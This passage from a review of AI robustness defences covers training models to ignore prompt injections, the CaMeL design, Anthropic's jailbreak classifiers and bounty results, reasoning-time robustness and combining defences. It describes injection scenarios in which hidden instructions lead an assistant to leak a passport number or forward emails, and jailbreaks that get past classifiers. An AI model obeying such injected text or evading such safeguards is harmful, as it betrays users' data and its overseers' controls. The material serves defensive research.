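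*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) re-tested circuit breaking with a stronger attack and concluded that its robustness may have been overestimated. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, which is a more practical concern for open-weight models.

### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

Preference training shows a model two answers to the same input and makes the better one more likely. SecAlign applies this to prompt injection, using inputs that contain a user's request and a document with an injected instruction. The preferred answer does what the user asked, and the other follows the injected instruction. The model has to distinguish instructions in the document from the user's request, but does not have to classify them as harmful.

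Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 for the same purpose with a different method. Shi and colleagues generated conversations in which an assistant uses tools such as email, then inserted injections that had worked against the model. They added a warning to the prompt to get safe answers, discarded any that still followed the injection, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour without needing a written answer to copy.

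To test the result, they ran three automated attack programs against the smaller "Flash" versions of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. An attack succeeded if the model sent a fictional user's passport number to the attacker through an email or a calendar entry. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack success, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | TAP | Actor Critic | Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|
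| Email (tool used in training) | 99.8% → 53.6% | 66.2% → 40.8% | 74.8% → 4.2% |
| Calendar (new tool) | 100% → 94.6% | 96.8% → 59.6% | 98.6% → 0% |

Average attack success fell from 89% to 42%. That is a drop of 47 percentage points, or slightly more than half, although Shi and colleagues call it a reduction of about 47%. The average drop was almost the same for both tools, so the model learned something more general than how to protect its email, but TAP's attacks on the calendar still nearly always succeeded. The training attacks also came from the same three programs as the test attacks, and Shi and colleagues concede that protection against other kinds of attack is impossible to quantify.

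The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 is also more capable. Shi and colleagues found that more capable versions of Gemini were not reliably harder to attack. Models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack, because they also follow the attacker's instructions better. The training may therefore have helped more than the table suggests.

Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of general ability. Their evidence is that Gemini 2.5 scored as well as other leading models on LMArena, a site where people vote on competing models' answers. A comparison with a Gemini 2.5 trained without the hostile examples would be stronger evidence, because the general improvement between versions could easily mask a small loss.

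The results depended heavily on the choice of attack. Shi and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. They note that without the later adaptive attacks, they would have greatly overestimated the new model's security.

In one of these tests, the training did less than a warning, placed after the retrieved text, that told the model not to reveal the user's private information. Against TAP on the calendar task, the warning alone reduced attack success on Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, while training alone left Gemini 2.5 at 94.6%. With both, attack success was 6.2%. The drawback is that users sometimes want to share private information, such as a passport number with a travel agent. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning suits their simple test, in which the attacker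 needs only one extra action, and may fail in longer tasks.

Most of the other defences added to Gemini 2.0 helped much less. One filter rejected retrieved text that looked statistically unusual, but even with the threshold set to reject 1% of harmless text, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a system design from 2025, limits what can happen if a model follows an injected instruction. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan for it as a short program, which ordinary software then runs. When a step requires reading an untrusted document, a second model without access to tools extracts the information. The software labels every piece of data with its origin and checks these labels against a set of rules before each action.

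Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the amount shown on an invoice. The plan is to read the invoice, find the amount and the account number, and make the payment. If the invoice also contains an instruction to forward the user's emails, the assistant doesn't forward them, because the plan has no such step and the invoice can't add one. The invoice could still contain a false account number. The software tracks that the number came from outside, so a rule could require the user to approve the payment first.

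CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, which is a considerable advantage over training and filters. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which restricts the tools a program may use. A sandbox that allows email can't stop an injected instruction from sending confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL checks each use of a tool, taking into account where the data came from.

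CaMeL's guarantee holds only if its rules are sound and the software enforces them correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the design for writing its plans in a restricted form of Python, whose general-purpose features make it hard to prove where information can flow. The paper suggests a simpler language designed for security, with bounded loops and explicit conditions. CaMeL also does not make a document's content reliable, so text hidden in a report can still distort a summary of it.

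The design also makes some tasks harder. An assistant can't plan every step in advance if the user asks it to do whatever the latest email requires. Frequent requests for approval would remove much of the benefit of an assistant, and users might start approving everything. CaMeL therefore suits routine tasks with predictable steps, such as paying invoices, better than open-ended ones.

### Classifiers around the model

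Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supplements the model's own refusal training with separate classifiers to defend against jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues begin with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted subjects, such as school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers for each subject, which are then translated and rephrased. The classifiers are trained on this synthetic data. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the list and retrain the classifiers without retraining the main model.

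One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Because this check doesn't require the complete answer, users can start reading immediately.

Anthropic first tested a prototype by paying outsiders to attack it. About 183 active participants together spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, so it was far too strict to use.

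The trial also uncovered a programming error outside the classifiers, which a test of the classifiers alone would have missed. The error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged an answer, so one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak.

An improved version had a longer list of permitted subjects and smaller classifiers, and covered only chemical weapons. On a large set of generated jailbreak attempts, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased the computation needed for answers by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that could be due to chance.

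The low refusal rate depends partly on the narrow subject. With a constitution covering all four kinds of weapon, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. Refusals also rose more for chemistry questions than for others, so a chemistry teacher would be refused more often than the average user.

### The public trial

The generated attempts were a fixed set, so they could not adapt to the classifiers. A public trial in February 2025 was a harder test. According to Anthropic's online account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded with all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

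The conditions helped the attackers in two ways. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the recipe to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses as they appeared. But the trial lasted only a week, and some real attackers have more time and stronger motives.

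In the trial, a group of a few hundred people found a universal jailbreak within a week, so the 4.4% figure does not mean that an attacker has little chance. The classifiers still made the search long and laborious, which helps a great deal against attackers without much skill or patience.

### A cheaper second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described a successor. Further testing had shown that some harmful exchanges look innocent when one classifier reads only the request and another reads only the answer. The new system replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads both together. This needed about 50% more computation than the previous system.

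To reduce the computation, they then used two classifiers in sequence. A small one reads every exchange and passes about a tenth of them to a larger one for a decision. The small classifier uses about a third as much computation per exchange as the larger one, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the computation of running the larger one on every exchange. The small classifier accounts for about 77% of that total, which made it the obvious part to replace.

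The final system replaces it with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the main model's own activations:

probability of harm = σ( w · activations + b )

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the function σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The main model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights takes about 377,000 FLOP per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights. During training, they average the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide.

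| System | Added computation (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found / attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

Here, a serious weakness means an attack that obtains harmful answers to more than five of the eight test questions. The clearest improvement is the saving in computation. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

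The evidence that the final system is also the most robust is much weaker. At the rate for the two classifiers in sequence, 198,000 attempts would reveal an average of 1.7 serious weaknesses, and one or none almost half the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, they would reveal one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between some trials. As a group, the newer designs seem harder to break than the old one, but there are too few successful attacks to rank the newer designs against each other.

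Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in refusals also needs care, because it compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Cunningham and colleagues' own test of the previous generation gave 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. All these rates are low. At 0.05%, a service with a million requests a day would refuse about 500. Some of those would be real attacks, so the rate of wrongful refusals should be lower.

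A successful jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested how two attacks on the previous system affected Claude Opus 4's answers to difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may receive unreliable instructions, though the gap between the two results suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

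Separate classifiers protect only a model that the company runs itself. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the classifiers. Open-weight developers therefore depend on methods that change the model, such as latent training or filtering the pretraining data.

### More reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether writing more steps makes two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more robust without training against the attacks. In some tests, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore hostile text in a marked part of the prompt. In others, they answered questions using web pages that contained injected instructions.

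Attack success usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. In some of the arithmetic tests it rose at first, apparently because a model with very little time to reason couldn't carry out the attacker's instruction either. Reasoning also improves ordinary performance, so this defence doesn't reduce accuracy on clean inputs, but it adds computation and delay to every answer.

Longer reasoning didn't help reliably with harmful requests. An automated attacker usually needed only a few attempts to find a wording that produced useful information without clearly breaking the rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, since more time to think helps a judge apply a clear law but doesn't make a vague law clear. For many requests, people also disagreed about whether an answer was harmful.

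The researchers also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. A successful attack took 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels between them all took about 16, so the benefit did not grow steadily. Attacks that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Roughly doubling the number of attempts an attacker needs is a modest gain for a service that anyone can query thousands of times.

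In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that smaller open models also become more robust when they reason for longer. However, longer reasoning made the models less robust when the reasoning steps were accessible. A company that lets outsiders see a model's reasoning therefore can't assume that longer reasoning is safer.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* suggests why reasoning helps more after training on similar attacks. If an attacked input is too unlike anything in the training data, the model may fail to follow its security instructions, however long it reasons.

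The experiments used attacked images and three related models that accept both images and text. One model had no adversarial training, one had light adversarial training that changed only the image-reading part, and one had heavy adversarial training throughout. Each classified 200 photographs, first directly and then after reasoning.

| Adversarial training | Ordinary images, direct → with reasoning | Attacked images, direct → with reasoning |
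|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-v1.5) | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| Light (FARE-LLaVA-v1.5) | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Heavy (Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5) | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

On attacked images, reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for the model without adversarial training and by 11 for the one with heavy adversarial training. The 4.5-point difference is only nine photographs, so this test alone is weak support for the explanation. Adversarial training improved accuracy on attacked images much more than reasoning did, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images. After reasoning, the heavily trained model scored 9.5 points lower on ordinary images than the model without adversarial training.

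A white-box test gave stronger support. The extra computation came from repeating a security reminder in the prompt up to five times instead of from longer reasoning. With a very large perturbation budget of 64/255, the average number of search steps needed for a successful attack rose from 25 to 63 for the model with heavy adversarial training, but only from 6 to 7 for the model without it. Greater size did not replace such training, since two much larger models that lacked it gained little from reasoning about attacked images.

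These results suggest that a developer should train against attacks first and add reasoning afterwards. It is uncertain whether the same order is best for text. The o1 models that Zaremba and colleagues tested had no special training against the attacks, yet reasoning often helped them a great deal. This is consistent with the explanation, because hostile text may be closer to a language model's training data than an altered photograph is.

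### Developers' figures and outside tests

Nearly all the figures for Gemini, Claude and the o1 models come from the companies that sell them. Google tested its models without the public product's extra guardrails, so the 94.6% success rate on the calendar task doesn't measure the risk that a Gemini user faced in 2025. The tests also don't show how much the guardrails would have reduced that rate.

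Anthropic's trials were more open because outsiders carried out the attacks, but the company still chose the questions, designed the grading and published the results. The UK government's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the research organisation FAR.AI also tested versions of the classifiers. The rates in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison come from Anthropic's own programme.

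In 569,000 attempts on the system with two classifiers in sequence, paid participants in the programme found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that gets detailed answers to every question. Cunningham and colleagues report that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with considerable effort and automated tools. The absence of a universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on the final system is therefore only limited evidence about what a well-equipped group could do.

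Defences from academic research deserve at least as much caution. In October 2025, researchers reported that most of the published defences they tested failed against stronger adaptive attacks. A company that runs its own model can respond by retraining a classifier, but a developer that has released a model's weights can't repair the copies people have downloaded.

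## Trials that compare several stages on the same task

Most studies of robustness examine one stage at a time, each with its own task, attack and baseline. If robustness rises six points with extra data in one study and three points with a new architecture in another, the second study may have started from a stronger model. A trial that applies defences from several stages to the same models and data removes this difference, so it provides the most direct evidence for choosing between stages.

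Trials that compare several stages on the same task are rare. Some studies compare two or three stages, as in the tests of TENT against AugMix and of filtered pretraining data against circuit breaking. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work on combining defences mostly examined two at a time. One reason is that the number of models to train grows quickly. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) needed 2,236 training runs, averaging only about 17 minutes each, to compare seven defences.

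### Forecasting with faulty sensors

The benchmark SensorFault-Bench tests models that read 96 hours of measurements and predict what comes next. It uses four datasets: air pollution in Beijing, the power output of a wind turbine, seven readings from an electricity transformer, and road occupancy at 862 motorway sensors in California. Models forecast one quantity for the next six hours on the Beijing and turbine datasets, and every sensor for the next 96 hours on the transformer and motorway datasets.

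Windmann and colleagues simulated eight faults in the test histories, all of them common corruptions rather than attacks, and left the true future values unchanged. Four faults alter the readings: random noise, a constant offset, a weakened signal and a single spike. Two distort the timing. In another, some sensors stick at one value, and in the last, all the readings stop for a while. Severity varies at random, and at its maximum the noise is as large as a sensor's normal variation.

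The seven defences cover all four stages:

- Data preparation: fault augmentation trains on seven other kinds of simulated fault, and randomised training trains on randomly altered histories.
- Training: adversarial training uses projected gradient descent, and an adaptive robust loss adjusts how much weight large errors receive.
- Architecture: RevIN, a normalisation layer, rescales each sensor's history by its own average and spread and reverses the rescaling in the forecast.
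- Post-processing: an ensemble combines the forecasts of several models, and randomised smoothing combines forecasts from noisy copies of the input.

The researchers added each defence except RevIN to five architectures and compared each defended architecture with its undefended version. They added RevIN to only four because the fifth already normalises its inputs.

They measured error as the average squared difference between forecast and actual values. The degradation score is

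degradation = error under the worst of the eight faults / error on clean data

On the clean wind-turbine data, a naive forecaster that repeats the last reading has an error of 0.389. Noise raises this to 0.514, so the degradation is 0.514 / 0.389, or 1.32. A score of 1 means that no fault increases the error.

As with other ratios of this kind, a worse model can get a better score. On the traffic data, the simple linear model DLinear has a degradation of 1.18 and the transformer PatchTST has 1.68. But PatchTST has the lower error both on clean data (0.453 against 0.684) and under its worst fault (0.759 against 0.806). Windmann and colleagues therefore report both errors as well as the ratio.

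### Noise and missing readings call for different defences

The table gives each defence's average effect on degradation in the main run. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Defence | Stage | Beijing air | Wind turbine | Transformer | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault augmentation | Data preparation | −0.039 | −0.019 | −0.001 | −0.025 |
| Randomised training | Data preparation | −0.146 | −0.036 | −0.004 | +0.011 |
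| Adversarial training | Training | −0.136 | −0.059 | 0.000 | +0.023 |
| Adaptive robust loss | Training | −0.024 | +0.144 | +0.001 | −0.007 |
| RevIN | Architecture | +0.053 | +0.110 | +0.124 | +0.267 |
| Ensemble | Post-processing | +0.007 | −0.023 | −0.005 | −0.019 |
| Randomised smoothing | Post-processing | +0.001 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.021 |

No defence was best in every case. Adversarial training and randomised training helped most on the Beijing and wind-turbine data, where noise was usually the most damaging fault. On the Beijing data, adversarial training lowered average degradation from 1.38 to 1.25. Randomised training lowered it slightly more but raised error on clean data by 0.026, compared with 0.004 for adversarial training.

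On the traffic data, missing readings did the most damage. Adversarial training lowered error by 0.020 on clean data but by only 0.016 under the worst fault, so degradation increased even though the models were more accurate in both conditions. A plausible reason is that adversarial training prepares a model for small changes to many readings, whereas a gap in the data removes up to half of the history. In one of two repeat runs, however, adversarial training raised error under faults by 0.012.

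Fault augmentation had the best average on the traffic data, but nearly all of its benefit came from PatchTST, whose degradation fell by 0.174. Degradation rose by an average of 0.012 across the other four architectures. The faults used for training are classified as different from those in the test, but one of them, packet loss, seems very similar to missing data. The result is therefore modest evidence that training on simulated faults protects against unfamiliar ones.

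Ensembles reduced error most consistently. They lowered average clean error on all four datasets in all three runs, and lowered error under the worst fault in 11 of the 12 cases. They had little effect on degradation because both errors fell together. An ensemble is a safe choice for an operator who cares about the size of the error rather than the ratio and can run several models for each forecast.

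RevIN lowered clean error on the transformer and traffic data but increased degradation on every dataset. On the traffic data, average clean error fell from 0.654 to 0.591, while error under the worst fault rose from 0.820 to 0.891. Windmann and colleagues suggest that a lasting fault distorts the average and spread that RevIN computes from the history, which in turn distorts the level of the forecast. When they made mild faults more common in the test, RevIN's extra error under faults on the traffic data disappeared.

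The most damaging fault also depends on what the model has to forecast. On the transformer data, missing or stuck readings were the worst fault for all seven undefended forecasters when they predicted every sensor 96 hours ahead. When they predicted only the oil temperature, noise or a weakened signal was the worst for all seven. An operator choosing a defence therefore has to consider what the model forecasts as well as the type of sensor.

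### The undefended model matters as much

Differences between undefended architectures were often larger than the effect of any defence. On the Beijing data, adversarial training lowered DLinear's error under the worst fault from 0.536 to 0.425. GRU, a recurrent network, had an error of 0.352 without any defence, and adversarial training did not improve it. On the wind-turbine data, GRU was again the best undefended model under faults, but adversarial training lowered its error from 0.368 to 0.353.

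Chronos-2 did not gain the robustness from broad pretraining that CLIP gained from varied training images. This large forecasting model, used without further training, had the highest degradation of the seven undefended forecasters on the transformer data (1.45) and the traffic data (1.91). On the wind-turbine data, its error on clean data was slightly higher than the error from repeating the last reading.

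The choice of training settings can affect robustness more than a defence does. The researchers trained PatchTST three times on the Beijing data, each time choosing the settings by clean error alone. Clean error stayed between 0.330 and 0.338, but degradation was 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. In the second run, 14 groups of settings had a clean error within 3% of the best on the validation data. Four of them, with a wide network and a high learning rate, had an average degradation of 2.39, mostly because the resulting models overreacted to spikes. The other ten averaged 1.33. A developer can avoid such a failure by testing the leading candidates on simulated faults before choosing one, which requires no extra training.

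Selecting the defended models by their error on faulty data also makes some defences look better. When Windmann and colleagues did this, fault augmentation's improvement on the Beijing data grew from 0.039 to 0.090. Adversarial training and ensembles remained the most reliable defences.

The averages cover only five architectures, and the test applies one fault at a time, whereas a power failure could leave some sensors stuck and others silent. Windmann and colleagues also standardised the severity of the faults without estimating how often such faults occur, so a wind-farm operator would need to repeat the comparison on recorded faults.

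### Combining defences on CIFAR-10

A developer who faces several threats may need more than one defence, but one defence can weaken another. Sharma and colleagues built a framework, Landseer, that runs defences in sequence and measures how each affects the others. They surveyed 35 published defences against malicious inputs, poisoning, privacy attacks, model theft and unfair decisions. Eleven had no public code. Others worked only on tabular data or had faults the researchers could not repair. In the end, 11 of the 35 ran together, and Landseer combined them in more than 700 ways on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small convolutional network.

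Interference means that adding one defence changes another's score. Sharma and colleagues ignored changes below 2% and called those between 2% and 5% moderate and larger ones severe. The table shows results for pairs that include adversarial training or a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a company prove it owns a model.

| First defence | Second defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Removing outliers before training | Both scores improved severely |
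| Adversarial training | Pruning backdoors after training | Conflict |
| Adversarial training | Cleaning inputs with MagNet | Robust accuracy improved severely |
| Watermark in the training data | Adversarial training | Conflict |
| Watermark in the training data | Removing outliers before training | No change |
| Watermark in the training data | Pruning backdoors after training | Conflict |

Moving a defence to another stage can remove a conflict. Cleaning the data to protect against poisoning worked well with adversarial training, but pruning the finished network for the same purpose conflicted with it. Pruning also conflicted with watermarking, because the watermark in this trial was itself a backdoor and pruning targets backdoors whether the owner or an attacker planted them. A tenth of the training images carried a patch that the owner could later use as a trigger.

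The order of defences within a stage sometimes mattered too. Removing outliers and adding a watermark both change the training data, and their order made no difference when a developer used only those two. When adversarial training followed, removing outliers first made the watermark more than 5% easier to detect. When pruning followed instead, removing outliers first improved the watermark by a similar amount but moderately lowered the score for handling outliers. Removing outliers first probably helps the watermark because a filter applied after watermarking discards some marked images as outliers.

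Defences applied before or during training interfered with other defences in more than 95% of their combinations. Sharma and colleagues conclude that defences at later stages may be easier to combine. This is plausible because a change to the data or weights affects everything that follows, whereas a check on finished predictions does not change the model. The 95% may include helpful effects as well as harmful ones, so it does not mean that early defences nearly always do damage.

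Several details make the individual results less reliable. When checking whether published code worked, the researchers accepted differences of up to 3% as normal variation between runs. Their threshold for interference was 2%, so some moderate effects may be chance. Each defence also kept its original optimiser, so a conflict between optimisers would count as a conflict between defences.

One result looks like a measurement problem. Robust accuracy fell sharply when the researchers combined five defences, including adversarial training and MagNet. It then rose sharply when they added either a fingerprinting tool, which checks whether a model is a copy, or a tool that explains predictions. Both tools only examine a finished model, so neither should change how many attacked images the model classifies correctly.

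MagNet cleans inputs with a small network trained to reconstruct ordinary images. The improvement from adding it to adversarial training also needs a stronger test, because Sharma and colleagues do not name the attack they used to measure robust accuracy. Stronger attacks erased the apparent gains from adding a diffusion purifier or MeanSparse to adversarially trained networks, although MixedNUTS withstood an attack designed for it.

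Landseer measures clean accuracy, but Sharma and colleagues don't report it for the combinations, so the trial can't show how much ordinary performance a combination loses. Two defences that each lower accuracy by five points might together lower it by five if they cause the same extra errors, or by ten if they cause different ones.

### Effects on other risks

A defence can also make a model more vulnerable to a threat it wasn't designed to address. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, call these effects unintended interactions. Their main example is adversarial training, which makes membership inference easier. In membership inference, an attacker uses a model's behaviour to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. If a hospital trained the model on patients with one disease, learning that a person's scan was included reveals their diagnosis.

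Duddu and colleagues suggest that overfitting and memorisation cause many of these interactions. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns a single training example:

memorisation = chance of a correct answer when trained with the example − chance when trained without it

If a model labels an unusual scan correctly 90% of the time when trained on it, but 30% of the time when trained without it, its memorisation of that scan is 0.6. Attackers look for such differences. Adversarial training can produce a very large gap between familiar and new images, as it did in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

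If this explanation is right, adding generated images to the training data may also protect the privacy of the people in the original data, because more data reduces overfitting. Using a larger network, another common way to improve robustness, may expose them further because it can memorise more. A developer who works with medical records therefore has an extra reason to try more data before a larger model.

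Such interactions remain hard to predict without running the defences. According to Sharma and colleagues, Duddu and others later proposed a method for predicting whether two defences conflict. It predicted that adversarial training would work well with removing backdoors after training, but Sharma and colleagues found a conflict in their own experiments. Their results agreed with at least one earlier study on 13 of the 15 pairs they checked. The disagreements may come from different versions of a defence, since two methods of adversarial training can have different side effects.

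Some methods work better together, as adversarial training and extra reasoning seemed to do on attacked images. Developers therefore need to test the complete system they plan to use, with an attack designed to account for every part.

### Paying once or for every prediction

Adversarial training adds computation once, while randomised smoothing adds it to every prediction. The number of predictions at which the totals meet is

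break-even = computation for robust training / (extra runs per prediction × computation per run)

Suppose robust training takes 10^21 FLOP, roughly the scale of the record CIFAR-10 network, and one run of the model takes an assumed 10^10 FLOP. A smoothing certificate takes 100,000 runs, or 10^15 FLOP per prediction. Certifying about a million predictions (10^21 / 10^15) would therefore take as much compute as the robust training.

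The answer depends greatly on the size of the training run. Training the same model on 10 million images, counting repeats, with a ten-step search takes about 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP, at 23 units of work per image.

| Defence at prediction time | Break-even against 10^21 FLOP | Break-even against 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One extra run | 100 billion predictions | 230 million predictions |
| Smoothing with 100 runs, no certificate | 1 billion | 2.3 million |
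| Smoothing with 100,000 runs and a certificate | 1 million | 2,300 |

At a million predictions a day, certified smoothing would use as much computation in one day as the entire record training run. Smoothing without certificates would take nearly three years to use that much. If a service certified only the most important 1% of its predictions and used 100 runs for each of the others, it would match the training run's computation after about 90 million predictions.

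These figures leave out the computation needed to train the smoothed model, which is small if the developer downloads a suitable denoiser and classifier. They also assume that robust training happens once. A company that retrains its model every month must repeat adversarial training every month, so only that month's predictions count towards the break-even point. Smoothing can also be too slow for some uses, even when there are so few predictions that it needs less computation overall. A car, for example, cannot wait two minutes for a certificate.

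Adversarial training and smoothing would provide different protection even if they used the same amount of computation. Adversarial training offers some protection against L∞ changes of 8/255 but no proof, whereas smoothing gives a proof that rarely covers changes that large. Smoothing therefore does little for a company that needs protection against changes of that size, however much computation it uses. If a company must prove its claim to a regulator, it cannot do so with adversarial training alone.
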